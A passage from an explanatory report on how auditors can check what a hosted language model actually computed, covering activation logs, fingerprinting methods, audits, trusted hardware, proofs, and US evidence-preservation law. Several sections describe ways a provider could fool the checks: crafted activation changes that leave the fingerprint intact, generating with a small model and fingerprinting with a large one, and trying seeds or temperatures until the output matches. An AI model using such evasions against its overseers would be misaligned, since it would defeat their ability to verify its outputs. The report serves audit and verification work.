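A host should therefore protect activation logs at least as carefully as the chats. If it deleted a customer's transcript but kept the vectors, it might still be able to recover what she wrote. Removing her name from the text after the activations were recorded wouldn't remove it from the vectors. Google's researchers trained and tested their probes partly on user traffic with personal information already removed. This works for research, but an expert can't do the same with the refund conversation, because changing the text would change the activations.

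### Trade secrets and promises not to keep data

Developers also have commercial reasons to keep activations private. The vectors reveal a model's width, and a complete recording reveals its number of layers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues would not publish how much computation their probes actually use because it depended on confidential details of the model's architecture, and gave illustrative figures instead. Guo and colleagues likewise treat a model's internal states as information an auditing system should hide from users.

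A large log could reveal more than the model's dimensions. Vectors recorded before and after a layer are examples of its inputs and outputs, and a competitor could use millions of them to train a copy of the layer. The refund answer would provide far too few vectors for this. The developer could reduce the risk further by letting an independent expert examine them on the developer's computers and take away only the scores.

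Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Such an agreement may also forbid activation logs, depending on its wording. If someone could recover the prompts from the logged activations, the provider would have difficulty arguing that it had complied.

Providers can limit the privacy risk in several ways, although each makes the record less useful or harder to manage:

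- **Deleting recordings after a short time.** A 30-day limit would reduce the amount of data at risk, but would help only customers who complained within 30 days.
- **Encrypting each conversation separately.** If the travel company held the key, the host couldn't read the vectors alone, and destroying the key would make every copy unreadable. The company could also destroy evidence against itself this way, so an independent party might need to hold a second copy of the key.
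- **Asking for consent.** The travel company could agree to recording in its contract, but the conversation also contains its customer's personal information, and she might refuse.

Saving token ids for a later replay avoids much of the cost but not the privacy problem, since anyone with the tokenizer can turn the ids back into text. But the host doesn't have to keep the ids. It could return them to the travel company with each answer and keep only the weights, the engine and the deployment settings. The host could then honour a zero-retention agreement, and the travel company would still have what it needed to request a replay.

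### When a recording is better than a replay

Recording activations is most valuable when nobody will be able to run the model again. If a developer plans to delete the weights, saved activations may be the only way to examine an answer later, along with a saved probe or the labelled activations needed to train one. The weights are much less likely to be lost if the developer has promised to preserve them, or if the model was published and many people have copied it.

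Lost routing information is a weaker reason to record vectors. In a mixture-of-experts model, a recorded vector contains the effect of the experts the model used. But a host can save the routing record instead, which took only 384 bytes per token in the earlier example, compared with 16 KB for a vector. The person examining the output can then replay the same route at every layer.

A recording is also better than a replay when it's unclear what the service ran. Suppose the host had secretly steered the model, as in the earlier example. A vector recorded after the steering would give a score of 0.5, while an ordinary replay would give −1.0. From the gap, the expert could infer that something was missing from the file, such as a steering vector, an adapter or a fault on the server, but not which one. If the host had recorded a layer before the steering took effect, the two scores would agree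 and the expert could miss the steering.

Recording activations is also useful when a score is close to the threshold. More replays can't settle such a score, but a vector saved in its original number format can, because it contains the original rounding error. A saved vector also helps if a quantized service set its activation scale from other customers' tokens, since an expert couldn't recover those tokens later.

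Outside these cases, an expert can usually learn more from a replay using saved tokens and preserved weights than from recorded activations, because the expert can choose any layer and change the prompt.

A host could make those replays more informative by recording a small random sample of its traffic. Saving the activations from every layer for one conversation in 10,000 would produce about 131 TB per trillion tokens of traffic. The host could replay the sampled conversations, measure how far the results differed from the recordings, and then delete the vectors. The refund conversation would almost certainly not be in the sample, but the expert would know how closely replays on that service had matched live answers at the time. If the host also saved a fingerprint of a few bytes with each answer, the expert could check the refund conversation itself.

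## How can anyone check that a reconstruction matches the original computation?

Suppose the host agrees to replay the refund answer and sends the expert a file of activations. The host chose the weights, prompt and software for the replay, and it may lose money if the expert's reading goes against it. By mistake or on purpose, it could have run a newer model or left out an adapter, and the replay would still have returned plausible numbers. The expert can't detect this from the replay alone, because nothing in it dates from the day of the conversation. The expert also needs data that the service recorded when it gave the answer and that the host could not have changed since.

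### What the host can fix in advance

A developer can commit to its weights by publishing a hash of them on the day it releases a model. If the files used in a later replay have the same hash, they are the files the developer had on release day. Guo and colleagues begin their auditing method with this step, which ties the provider to one model without revealing its weights. The hash doesn't show that the service loaded those files for a particular customer.

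*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) considers a provider that serves customers with one model and answers a tester's questions with another. To prevent this, the provider must commit to data from the computation before the tester asks for anything. It uses a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets it reveal one entry later and prove that the entry was in the original set. The refund assistant's host could have revealed the entry for "is" without disclosing the others. But the travel company would have needed to receive the commitment with the answer, because the host could have made a new hash of any data eight months later.

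Hashing the activations works only if the replay is bitwise identical, because changing one bit gives a completely different hash. Karvonen and colleagues note that if a service uses deterministic software whose one-pass replays match its original runs, a checker can run the model once and test for equality. On an ordinary service, an honest replay would almost always fail this test. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to an earlier scheme that hashed activations.

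Keeping the original activations to check against the hash would bring back the host's storage problem. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to 192 arrays of 64 × 4,096 numbers for one run of Llama-2-7B, which would take about 100 MB at two bytes per number. A more practical record is an activation fingerprint, a short summary that changes only slightly when the activations change slightly.

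### Activation-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues propose a fingerprint called Activation-DiFR, short for "divergence from reference". It works as follows:

1. The provider and the checker share a random seed, which gives both of them the same matrix P. The matrix has k rows and D columns, where D is the length of the activation vector and k is much smaller, such as 8.
2. While the model is answering, the provider multiplies the activation vector a by P and saves the result, f = Pa, which contains only k numbers.
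3. The checker later replays the recorded tokens, obtains the vector â and computes f̂ = Pâ.
4. The checker measures the distance between the fingerprints, d = ‖f − f̂‖, and compares it with the distances between honest runs.

In the three-number example, suppose P has a single row, (0.6, 0.8, 0). The original vector (0.4, 1.0, −0.6) has the fingerprint 0.24 + 0.80 = 1.04. The replayed vector (0.41, 0.99, −0.6) has the fingerprint 1.038, so the distance between the fingerprints is 0.002. If the host had used another model and obtained (1.0, −0.6, 0.4), the fingerprint would be 0.12 and the distance would be 0.92.

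This P ignores the third number, so a real fingerprint needs more rows. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections approximately preserve the distances between vectors, apart from a common scale factor. Compression therefore shrinks rounding noise and real differences by about the same proportion, so the checker can still tell them apart.

Someone who knows P can design a change to the activation that leaves the fingerprint the same. For example, adding (0.8, −0.6, 0) to the original activation leaves the fingerprint at 1.04 but moves the probe's score from −1.0 to 1.2, which reverses the verdict. After a dispute began, a host could try to alter the weights to produce such a change. A weight hash published earlier would reveal the alteration, so the fingerprint and hash together are stronger evidence than either alone. The expert must also check that the replay software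 doesn't add a steering vector.

With k = 8 and one byte per number, each token's fingerprint takes 8 bytes. At the prices used earlier, a service handling a trillion tokens a day would pay about $38,000 a month to keep eight months of fingerprints, compared with about $79 million a month for the full vectors from one layer.

### How well the fingerprint works

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, each in nine configurations. They used 2,000 prompts to collect about a million output tokens per configuration. The reference configuration ran vLLM in BF16 on an H200 GPU. Four others were legitimate variations that used a different GPU, four GPUs instead of one, or the Hugging Face library instead of vLLM. The last four each had one deliberate fault: 4-bit weights, an FP8 KV cache, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong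 random seed. They then replayed every text in a single pass on the reference configuration and tested whether the distances revealed the faults.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest model, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997 from only two tokens. The quantized cache was harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.951 from two tokens and 0.998 from eight. With false alarms limited to 1%, the method did no better than chance at detecting the wrong seed or temperature, as expected, because those settings affect only the sampling.

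The refund answer has about nine tokens, so a fingerprint of each one could have given the expert a useful check. But Karvonen and colleagues drew the tokens for each test at random from many answers. Tokens in one answer share the same context, so nine of them may provide less independent evidence than nine from separate conversations.

### TOPLOC

TOPLOC (Ong et al.) keeps the 128 largest values in the last layer's vector, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. It treats each value and its position as a point and stores a polynomial that passes through all the points. For example, if the only points were the value 3 at position 2 and the value 9 at position 5, the polynomial would be y = 2x − 1. The checker finds the positions of the largest values in the replay, evaluates the polynomial there and compares the results with the replayed values. TOPLOC stores one polynomial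 for every 32 new tokens, and each takes about 258 bytes, compared with 768 for storing the 128 positions and values directly.

Comparing a replay's fingerprint with the original's can expose a missing or altered system prompt. Ong and colleagues compared 128 values and counted how many differed in the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size. At most 28 differed when they changed only the GPUs and attention kernels, and at least 67 differed when they secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos. A fingerprint of the refund answer might likewise have shown whether the replay contained the right refund terms.

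Ong and colleagues warn that minor prompt edits or slight fine-tuning may go undetected. An expert with a fingerprint should therefore also replay the answer without the refund terms, and again with a later version of them. If those replays match the fingerprint as well as the supposedly correct one does, the fingerprint can't show which terms the model received.

The number format of the replay also matters. In Ong and colleagues' tests, FP32 replays always failed to match answers the model had generated in BF16, even though the runs were honest. An expert who uses FP32 to get a repeatable probe score would need a separate BF16 replay to check this kind of fingerprint. Short answers are also difficult to check because the researchers saved one set of values for the prompt and one for every 32 new tokens, so a nine-token answer might have only the prompt's set.

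Karvonen and colleagues compared how many bytes per token Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC need to detect an FP8 cache with an AUC of 0.999. For Qwen3-30B-A3B served on an A100 and checked on an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 and TOPLOC needed 32. With an H200 for both serving and checking, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 and TOPLOC needed 0.56.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) describes another compact record, which takes 2 bytes per token, and reports a detection rate of 96.02%, against 82.59% for TOPLOC. The record commits to the residual stream after every block of the model, which would suit an expert whose probe reads a middle layer. The developers of the newer methods ran both comparisons, so independent tests would be useful.

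### Token-DiFR and old logs

The refund assistant's host didn't save an activation fingerprint, so the expert can't use these methods. Token-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, needs only the tokens, the sampling settings and the random seed, so an expert may be able to apply it to a log that wasn't designed for this purpose.

It relies on how vLLM and many other engines sample. For each token i in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number g(i) from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest value of

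z(i) = logit(i) + T × g(i)

where T is the temperature. This gives each token the same chance of selection as drawing from the softmax probabilities. With the same seed, the random numbers are the same too, so the checker should nearly always pick the same token as the service.

The Token-DiFR score is the gap between the token that the replay would pick and the token in the record:

score = z(replay's choice) − z(recorded token)

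If the two tokens are the same, the score is 0. If top-k or top-p should have excluded the recorded token, the gap is infinite, and the method replaces it with a fixed maximum.

In the refund example, the logits for "refundable" and "not" can be the logarithms of their probabilities, −0.48 and −1.20. Suppose the temperature is 1 and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.20 and 0.50. Their totals are then −0.28 and −0.70, so the replay picks "refundable", which matches the log, and the score is 0. If the log had contained "not" instead, the score would be 0.42.

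Over 98% of tokens typically matched in honest runs, but 76–85% still matched with the wrong seed, depending on the model, because the next token is often nearly certain whatever the random numbers are. With 4-bit weights and the correct seed, 92–93% matched.

### Does one short answer contain enough tokens?

The table shows how well Token-DiFR detected three of the faults in Qwen3-30B-A3B, measured by AUC, as the number of tokens increased.

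| Tokens | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.9999 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The refund answer has only nine tokens, so a full match would be weak evidence that the setup was correct. At the match rates for Llama-3.1-8B, and if the tokens are independent, all nine would match about 91% of the time with the correct setup (0.99⁹) and 47% of the time with 4-bit weights (0.92⁹). A full match would be only about twice as likely with the correct setup. It would be better evidence that the seed was correct, since all nine would match only about 8% of the time with the wrong seed.

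One large mismatch can be much more informative. In honest runs of Llama-3.1-8B on the reference setup, only about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.12. A score of 0.42 at "refundable" would be a strong sign of an error in the recorded prompt, seed, settings or model, or of a fault in the sampling software. Anthropic's token-selection bug could have left this kind of evidence, because a replay would pick the token that the faulty software had dropped.

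The host must have recorded the seed when it generated the answer. If it supplies a seed only after the dispute begins, it could have tried many seeds until one reproduced the answer. If a substitute model has a 1% chance of writing the refund sentence, the host would need about 100 attempts on average to find a seed that produces it, and the replay would then match perfectly.

If the seed is missing, the expert can still use Token-DiFR when the service ran at temperature 0, because the random numbers have no effect there. At other temperatures, the expert can calculate the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability) over the recorded tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that this method needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization. A provider can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature until a quantized model's cross-entropy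 matches the original's.

The expert could get enough tokens by checking other answers from the same deployment. If the travel company's assistant wrote 200 answers on the day of the complaint, averaging 50 tokens each, the log would contain 10,000 tokens. A good match would show that the service was generally running the claimed model that day. But this check, like other tests of a whole service, could miss a few misrouted requests.

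### When an honest replay looks like a quantized one

Researchers often read activations with Hugging Face's library because it is easier to modify than a serving engine. Karvonen and colleagues found that this choice made a surprisingly large difference for Qwen3-30B-A3B. On an H200, 99.9% of tokens matched when the service and the checker both used vLLM, but only about 95% did when the service used Hugging Face on the same type of GPU. That is slightly below the 96% for vLLM with an FP8 cache.

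The researchers describe the larger Token-DiFR scores as comparable to those from the quantized cache, but the average was 0.06 for Hugging Face, compared with 0.02 for the FP8 cache and 0.05 for 4-bit weights. The researchers don't know whether the mixture-of-experts design or a software detail caused the larger scores. The other two models showed almost no difference between Hugging Face and vLLM.

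An expert who replays a vLLM answer in Hugging Face could therefore find an unusually large difference even with the correct weights and tokens, and might mistakenly blame an honest host for tampering. Widening the tolerance to include Hugging Face makes real changes harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues added Hugging Face runs to their honest configurations, they could no longer easily detect the FP8 cache. They left Hugging Face out of their main comparison for this model.

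These tests measured sampled tokens, so they don't show how often the choice of software would change a probe's classification. If the probe works only in research software, the expert should first run the same token ids through that software and the original engine, and compare the logits, the activations and the probe's scores.

Even a large mismatch isn't enough to identify the cause. Karvonen and colleagues also tested five public services that offered Llama-3.1-8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each at a temperature of 0. Three differed noticeably from the BF16 reference. Two of those three used an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explained much of the gap. In a dispute, the expert should check the prompt before concluding that the host changed the model.

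### Auditing a whole service

Guo and colleagues designed IMMACULATE to detect widespread cheating by a provider that keeps its model secret. The provider publishes a hash of the model's weights and saves the logit records described earlier, which take up about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models. It sends the customer a hash of these records with the answer, and can delete the records after a deadline if nobody asks for an audit.

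An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and reveals its identity only after receiving the answers. The provider must then run the full-precision model with the recorded tokens and expert routes held fixed, so the auditor can compare the two runs' logits at each step.

One way to compare the two sets of probabilities is by their total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between them. If the service gave "refundable", "not" and all other words probabilities of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08, and the reference gives 0.60, 0.32 and 0.08, the distance is 0.02. In tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest BF16 runs, 1.7% with FP8, and 11% when an 8-billion-parameter model replaced the original.

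These rare large distances provide little evidence about a single short answer. If the steps were independent, a nine-token answer would have about a 14% chance of containing at least one distance above 0.1 under FP8, and about a 65% chance under the smaller model. Guo and colleagues' test instead flags an answer if too many of its steps exceed a threshold. It flagged only 1.3–10.3% of individual FP8 answers, but 42–99% of answers from substituted models.

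A low detection rate is enough for their purpose. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of those, about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once. The same test would usually miss FP8 in a single disputed answer. The saved logits would be more useful to the refund expert, if the host still had them, because the expert could use the hash sent to the travel company to check that nobody had changed them.

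### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. The hardware can sign an attestation, a statement identifying the loaded program. If that program checks the weights and signs each prompt and answer, the attestation can link the refund answer to a particular model. Unlike an activation fingerprint, the attestation can also cover the sampling that produced the words. The expert would still have to replay the answer to get activations, unless the program had saved them.

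Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 GPUs. The service needs compatible hardware, and Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that these GPU protections don't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers must also trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. A host can sign a receipt without special hardware, but Song objects that this is only a statement from the party under suspicion. Such a receipt could at least stop the host from changing its account later.

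An attestation can't be added to an old answer. The refund assistant's host could move its archived model to trusted hardware today and prove that it replayed the answer correctly, but that wouldn't show which model served the customer eight months ago.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing private inputs such as the model's weights. In principle, the host could prove that weights with the published hash produce a particular activation on the refund conversation. The expert could then use that activation without trusting the host's computers or seeing the weights.

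The reported computing times have fallen quickly. Karvonen and colleagues report that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes 986 seconds to prepare a commitment and 803 seconds to prove one pass of Llama-2-13B. They repeat an estimate by Ong and colleagues that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to commit and 18 days to prove, assuming a separate pass for every token. But *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, which fits the 803 seconds only if one pass covers about 2,000 tokens. An expert in a dispute already has the complete text and can process it in one pass, so the time to prove one pass is the more relevant figure.

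*Sable* itself takes 0.48–0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on a 32-billion-parameter model, partly because it uses a faster GPU. If that rate held, proving the 3,000-token refund conversation on that model would take about a minute. However, *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights. FlashProve does, but it takes 71–93 times as long as the model's normal prefill, according to Song. Other systems are slow even for tiny models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds to prove 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small on a CPU.

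Many of these systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model, while the service probably ran in BF16 or FP8. A valid proof can therefore cover a calculation that differs slightly from the one that produced the answer, as can a correct replay that uses the full-precision parent of a quantized model. For an expert, this is a more serious problem than the systems' computational overhead.

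Song's *FlashProve-Next* tries to avoid this by checking random parts of the original floating-point computation, allowing for rounding. The provider commits in advance to the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule. By Song's own measurements, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters takes about 450 seconds to produce and about 10 milliseconds to verify.

The default settings suit billing disputes better than disputes about a single word. They guarantee detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens break the rules. The host could have replaced "not" with "refundable" and still passed. Lowering the threshold to 10% would require more than six times as many samples and still wouldn't guarantee catching one changed token in a long answer.

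### A match doesn't show that the model wrote the text

Karvonen and colleagues distinguish between reconstructability and generation authenticity. An activation fingerprint can show that a model with given weights produces particular activations when it processes a text, but not that the model generated the text.

Ong and colleagues describe how a provider could exploit this by having a small, cheap model write the answer and then running the finished text through the large model to create the fingerprints. In the refund case, the small model might have written "Yes, the booking fee is refundable", and the large model might only have read it. A later replay of the large model would match every fingerprint. The probe would then show what the large model represented while reading the small model's claim, and the expert could mistake this for the internal state that produced the claim. The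 same would happen if an employee had typed the sentence.

The replay also shows how likely the model was to choose each word, which gives some evidence about whether it wrote the sentence. If the large model gives "refundable" a probability of 0.62, it could easily have written the sentence, but if the probability is one in a million, it probably didn't. Many models could write a short, ordinary sentence like this one, so a plausible probability doesn't show which model did.

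Researchers often answer this objection by arguing that the provider has to run the large model anyway to make a valid fingerprint, so it saves little or nothing by using a small one for the answer. Guo and colleagues similarly exclude providers that would use extra computation to deceive. This is reasonable for a provider trying to cut costs, but a host facing a lawsuit may willingly pay for one more run of the model. Sending the fingerprint with the original answer is a better safeguard, because the host would have had to plan any deception before anyone complained about a booking fee.

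To support a claim of authorship, the host should send each answer with an activation fingerprint, the seed, and a hash covering the fingerprint, seed, token ids and weight hash. A checker can use the fingerprint to test the activations and the seed to test whether the model would have produced those words. The seed test is weak for short answers, where trusted hardware would provide better evidence.

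| Method | What someone must keep beforehand | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | A hash published before the answer | The replay used the committed weight files | Whether the service used them for this customer |
| Hash of activations | A hash from a fully deterministic service, plus the token ids | The replay is bitwise identical to the hashed computation | Whether the model chose the words |
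| Activation-DiFR | A few numbers per token, the projection seed and the token ids | The replayed activations agree with the original ones to within normal rounding | Whether the model chose the words; changes designed to avoid the projection |
| TOPLOC | About 258 bytes per 32 tokens, plus the token ids | The largest last-layer values agree to within set limits | Whether the model chose the words; small changes to the prompt or weights |
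| Token-DiFR | Token ids, sampling settings and a seed fixed at the time | The model would probably have chosen these tokens with this seed | Small changes to the model, especially if the answer is short |
| IMMACULATE | A weight hash, the saved logits and a hash sent with the answer | The service's logits are close to those of the committed model | Many faults in a single answer; a provider willing to pay for deception |
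| Trusted hardware | A signed record linking the program, weights, prompt and answer | The identified program and weights produced the answer | Flaws in the hardware or program; the activations, unless the program saved them |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A weight hash and the exact tokens; the proof can come later | The committed weights give this result on this text | Whether the service ran this computation at the time; differences between the proved model and the deployed one |

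## What are providers obliged to keep, and can the other side get it?

Most of the checks available to the expert depend on records that the refund assistant's host may have had no legal duty to keep. In the United States, a company can usually delete records on its normal schedule until it has reason to expect a legal dispute. The European Union will require logs from some AI systems, but probably not from a travel company's chatbot. None of the preservation, logging or disclosure rules discussed here mentions activations.

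### When an American company has to stop deleting

A party must preserve evidence once it has notice that the evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it might be. A federal appeals court set out this standard in Fujitsu v. Federal Express (2001). Under Zubulake v. UBS Warburg (2003), a company must then suspend routine deletion and put a "litigation hold" on relevant documents. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, quote Fujitsu and cite Zubulake in a motion against the company.

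In the refund case, a complaint that the fee was unfair might not trigger the duty to preserve evidence, but a letter that threatened a claim and identified the conversation almost certainly would. The customer would probably sue the travel company, not the host. As an outsider to the dispute, the host would generally have no duty to preserve evidence until it received a subpoena, so it could keep deleting its records after the travel company had stopped. The travel company's duty covers whatever is in its possession, custody or control, which may include records that its contract entitles it to request from the host.

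Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the penalties for losing electronic information. It applies only if a party had a duty to preserve the information, the party failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the information cannot be restored or replaced through further discovery (the process in which each side obtains evidence from the other). If the loss harmed the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The harshest measures are telling the jury to presume that the missing information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, and deciding the whole case against that party. Both require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. Negligence is not enough, as the federal appeals court for New York confirmed in Hoffer v. Tellone (2025).

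The condition about replacement could decide most disputes over lost activations. If the tokens and weights survive, the host can argue that a replay replaces the original vectors. The customer could answer that no replay can recover the original rounding error, but this would matter only if the probe's score were near the threshold. A host that deleted the weights or the tokens after its duty began would be in a much weaker position, because it would also have made a replay impossible.

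### Server memory and oscilloscope readings

The closest precedents for activations concern data that a computer or an instrument held only briefly. In *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell* (Cooper, 2007), film studios sued the operators of TorrentSpy, a search engine for files used to share films. The studios wanted to know which files visitors had requested, when, and from which masked IP addresses. This information stayed in the server's memory (RAM) for up to six hours. The operators had never turned on the server's function for saving it to disk, according to ESJ's *avoiding the ramifications of storage retention* (2007).

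In their *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Defendants’ Motion for Review*, the operators objected that an order to start saving the data would force them to create records that would not otherwise exist. Judge Cooper nevertheless upheld the order. Rule 34, which governs requests for documents and data, covers information in any medium from which a party can obtain it, and she found nothing in the rule that excluded RAM.

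A month before the hearing, the operators had also begun sending visitors' requests through an outside company. Cooper upheld the finding that they still controlled the data, because they could route it back to their own servers at any time. A court could similarly find that the travel company controls the token ids if the company could record them by changing a setting in its account with the host.

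Cooper stressed that the order applied only to these defendants and only from its date onward, and that it came after a magistrate judge had weighed the burden against the data's relevance and the lack of another reasonable way to get it. The operators faced no sanctions for data that had already been lost. LLRX's *E-Discovery Update* (2007) points out that earlier case law would have given them little reason to think they had to keep it, and predicts that such short-lived information will rarely be important enough to require unusual preservation measures.

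A New York federal court had reached a different result in Convolve v. Compaq (2004). Engineers at the disk-drive maker Seagate, another defendant in the case, tuned their drives while watching waveforms on an oscilloscope. Each adjustment replaced the waveform on the screen, and the engineers didn't save the earlier ones. The court refused to penalise Seagate because it had no business reason to keep the waveforms and preserving them would have taken "heroic efforts".

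Activations arguably resemble the TorrentSpy data. They are held in a computer's memory, and engineers can copy them. vLLM's extraction feature is off by default, much as TorrentSpy's logging was. A provider that runs safety probes already reads activations for its own purposes, so it would have trouble comparing them to waveforms that nobody needed after the next adjustment.

However, a residual stream vector lasts for a tiny fraction of six hours, and recording the vectors takes far more storage than the few short entries per request that the studios wanted. The order in Bunnell also depended on there being no other source, whereas a replay can usually provide a close copy of the activations.

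Convolve is therefore the better comparison for the refund answer. The host had no reason to single out that conversation while its engine was overwriting the vectors, and recording every conversation would have been very expensive. Bunnell is more useful if the customer wants evidence about later answers. A court could, for example, order the host to record the activations at one layer whenever the travel company's assistant discussed booking fees over the next month. Those recordings would show how the assistant represented the refund terms during that month, but not how it represented them eight months earlier.

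Ignoring a dispute over short-lived data can still be risky. *Two Decisions* (2009), a digest of rulings on electronic evidence, describes Arista Records v. Usenet.com, in which a New York federal court imposed an adverse inference over "transitory" evidence. An adverse inference allows the jury to assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable. The ruling predates the current Rule 37(e), which took effect in 2015 and requires a judge to find first that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

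No American court appears to have decided whether a party must preserve activations or model weights. Courts have considered weights in deciding other questions. In Getty Images v. Stability AI (2025), for instance, an English court held that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. That ruling has no bearing on whether a developer may delete the weights.

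### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The main American dispute over a language model's records concerns text. In January 2025, the publishers suing OpenAI asked a New York federal court to make the company preserve its output logs, the records of what ChatGPT wrote to its users. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had not told her whether it would. On May 13, she ordered it to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

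Three days later, in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Wang declined to reconsider. OpenAI (2025) filed an objection with the district judge, Sidney Stein, but the order stayed in force. In October, Wang ended the duty to save new chats, effective September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved and continue preserving chats from accounts the publishers had flagged.

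The two sides also disputed how many older logs OpenAI should hand over. The publishers asked for 120 million chats but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search this sample and produce only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying information. In a November letter, OpenAI (2025) asked her to vacate the order and have the parties discuss how to narrow the sample.

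Stein affirmed the order on January 5, 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that chats that did not reproduce the publishers' articles were still relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, because they could show whether ChatGPT competed with the publishers. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected them well enough. In March, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

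Logs in this form would be unsuitable for a replay. The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI's first version of the 20 million chats contained over 19 billion redactions, and that Wang called it "unusable" before OpenAI produced a version with fewer. Even light redactions would change the activations, so the refund customer would need her own conversation in full. OpenAI's privacy argument would be much weaker against her request, because she would be asking for what she wrote herself.

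#### The sanctions motion

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI. They allege that it compressed tens of billions of consumer chats, which made them unsearchable, and deleted billions more that users had deleted or had told ChatGPT not to save. They allege that it also destroyed nearly all its API logs and continued to delete chats after the May 2025 order. They also say these deletions affected about 5% of the 20 million chats in the sample, and that OpenAI replaced those chats with others. The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that its logs show substantial copying of their work.

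The motion relies on Rule 37(b) as well as Rule 37(e). Rule 37(b) lets a court punish a party for disobeying its order, and the publishers cite decisions that applied the rule to negligence. If they are right, a court order to preserve particular records protects a customer much better than a letter to the host does.

OpenAI called the accusations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). In its formal opposition in August, it denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search for the publishers' material (Moreno, 2026). It also accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. CNA's September 17 account of the case, *OpenAI, Microsoft executives'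 quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*, covers the fair use arguments but mentions no decision on sanctions.

Some details in the motion matter to the refund case whichever side wins. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT logs in searchable tables for 30 days before deleting them or compressing them for longer storage, so a customer who complains within a month has a better chance of getting a complete record. In August 2025, an OpenAI employee told the court that he knew of no earlier effort to retrieve individual conversations from its main offline storage. OpenAI has also said it doesn't have possession, custody or control of the logs from its enterprise version of ChatGPT. If a host took the same position about the travel company's chats, the company would have to supply the record itself.

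### Asking for weights or a supervised replay

The expert needs the weights to run a replay, but a court will probably be reluctant to order the provider to produce them. In January 2026, the judge in xAI's antitrust suit against Apple and OpenAI ruled that source code was outside discovery. Federal courts usually require a party that wants a trade secret to show that it is relevant and necessary to its case. In Viacom v. YouTube (2008), a New York federal court refused to order disclosure of YouTube's search code because the plaintiffs had offered little more than speculation about what it might show. The court did order YouTube to produce its database of what people had watched.

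A developer could make a stronger objection to disclosing weights than to disclosing source code. Source code describes how a system works, but a competitor with the weights could run the model. The customer would also have to explain why she needed the weights, since her expert doesn't need a copy of the model to get a probe score for one sentence.

A supervised replay requires the developer to disclose much less. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, runs the recorded tokens through them, and gives the expert either the activations or only the probe scores. Rule 34 lets a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronic information, and a replay is arguably a test of the preserved model. The developer might object that discovery covers only existing evidence and that a replay creates something new, but Judge Cooper rejected a similar objection about TorrentSpy's unrecorded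 data.

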